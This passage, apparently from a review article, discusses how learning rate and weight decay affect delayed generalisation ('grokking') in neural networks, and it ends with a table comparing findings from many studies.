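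Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, studied networks that had first trained on part of the data. Such networks can end up less accurate on later data than networks that start from random weights. Temporarily raising the effective learning rate improved their generalisation, because it let them replace features they had learned too early. The rate then had to come down so that the networks could make fine adjustments. A low rate from the start would preserve useful and harmful features alike, so whether it helps in fine-tuning depends on how well the pre-trained features suit the new task.

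### Delayed generalisation without weight decay

Some networks fit their training set quickly, perform poorly on new examples for a long time and then improve abruptly. Researchers call this grokking and mostly study it in small networks that learn arithmetic. A run with a low learning rate might therefore look overfitted only because training stopped too early.

With weight decay, the delay before generalisation depends strongly on the decay strength λ. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten training runs at each strength on arithmetic modulo 97, with a learning rate η of 0.001. All ten runs generalised at strengths from 0.1 to 1, after about 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1. None did at 0.01 or 0.001. The networks generalised when ηλk was between 1.3 and 2.1, where k is the number of steps. A decay of 0.01 would therefore need well over 100,000 steps, so some of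 the failed runs may just have been too short.

A lower learning rate lengthens the delay between memorisation and generalisation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of 1,890 small transformers that learned addition modulo 23 by full-batch gradient descent, with 42 learning rates and 45 weight decay strengths. The boundary between networks that only memorised and networks that generalised followed η = A/λ, where η is the learning rate, λ is the decay strength and A is a constant, so a network with half the decay needs twice the learning rate to generalise. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a higher rate also shortened the delay when a nuclear-norm penalty replaced weight decay. In all these cases, a low rate slows down an explicit regulariser.

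If the relation η = A/λ held as the weight decay λ fell to zero, no finite learning rate η would be high enough for the network to generalise. But networks can generalise without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which delayed generalisation persists without it. In that model, regularisation changes the length of the delay and can stop the model from reaching a given test performance. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) cites earlier work that observed grokking with a squared loss and no regularisation.

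With cross-entropy, training without weight decay often stalls because the weights keep growing after the network has fitted its data, until the numbers become too extreme for the computer's precision. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by preventing that growth. A lower learning rate slows the growth per step, but it also slows the learning that would lead to generalisation.

Lyle and colleagues tested the rate more directly by training a transformer with one attention block on addition modulo 117. They used a fifth of the 13,689 possible pairs and trained for a million steps. Almost every network fitted its training pairs within a thousand steps. The researchers rescaled the weights to their initial length during training to keep the effective rate from falling. Raising the effective rate could then make a network generalise at any point in training, and the rates that did so also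 changed its internal features faster. A network that keeps a low effective rate can therefore stay in its memorising phase. However, rescaling controls the size of the weights, so these networks were still constrained.

### The main studies compared

In the last column, "middle" means that both lower and higher rates did worse.

| Study | Explicit regularisers | Comparison | Rate that did better |
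|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* | None, then weight decay | Same number of steps | Middle |
| *Depth Memory* | Unclear | Same number of steps | Middle |
| Wang and colleagues, diffusion model | None | Same number of steps | Middle |
| Das and colleagues | None | Same number of epochs, mostly to a full fit | Low tied with small starting weights and small batches; otherwise a higher rate |
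| *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* | None | Same number of epochs, to a full fit | Low, but batch size also differed |
| Sadrtdinov and colleagues, controlled setting | None, but fixed weight length | Same training loss | Highest that converged |
| RBC Borealis, sweep from Prince's textbook | Unclear | Same training time | High |
| Gomez-Uribe | Unclear | Convergence | Middle ratio of rate to batch size |
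| Smith and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | None | To a full fit | Middle |
| Smith and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay, augmentation | Long runs, best epoch | 8 to 16 times the best rate for training accuracy |
| Lyle and colleagues, arithmetic | Fixed weight length | Same number of steps | High |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Weight decay | Same number of epochs, then same loss | Low, then a tie |
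| Li, Wei and Ma, patch test | Weight decay | Same number of epochs | High, then low |
| D'Angelo and colleagues, image networks | Weight decay | Same number of epochs | High, then low |
| Li, Lyu and Arora | Weight decay, augmentation | Standard run against 5,000 epochs at a low rate | Tie |
| Vysyaraju and colleagues | Dropout | Same number of epochs | Lower when the base rate was 0.1, higher when it was 0.01 |
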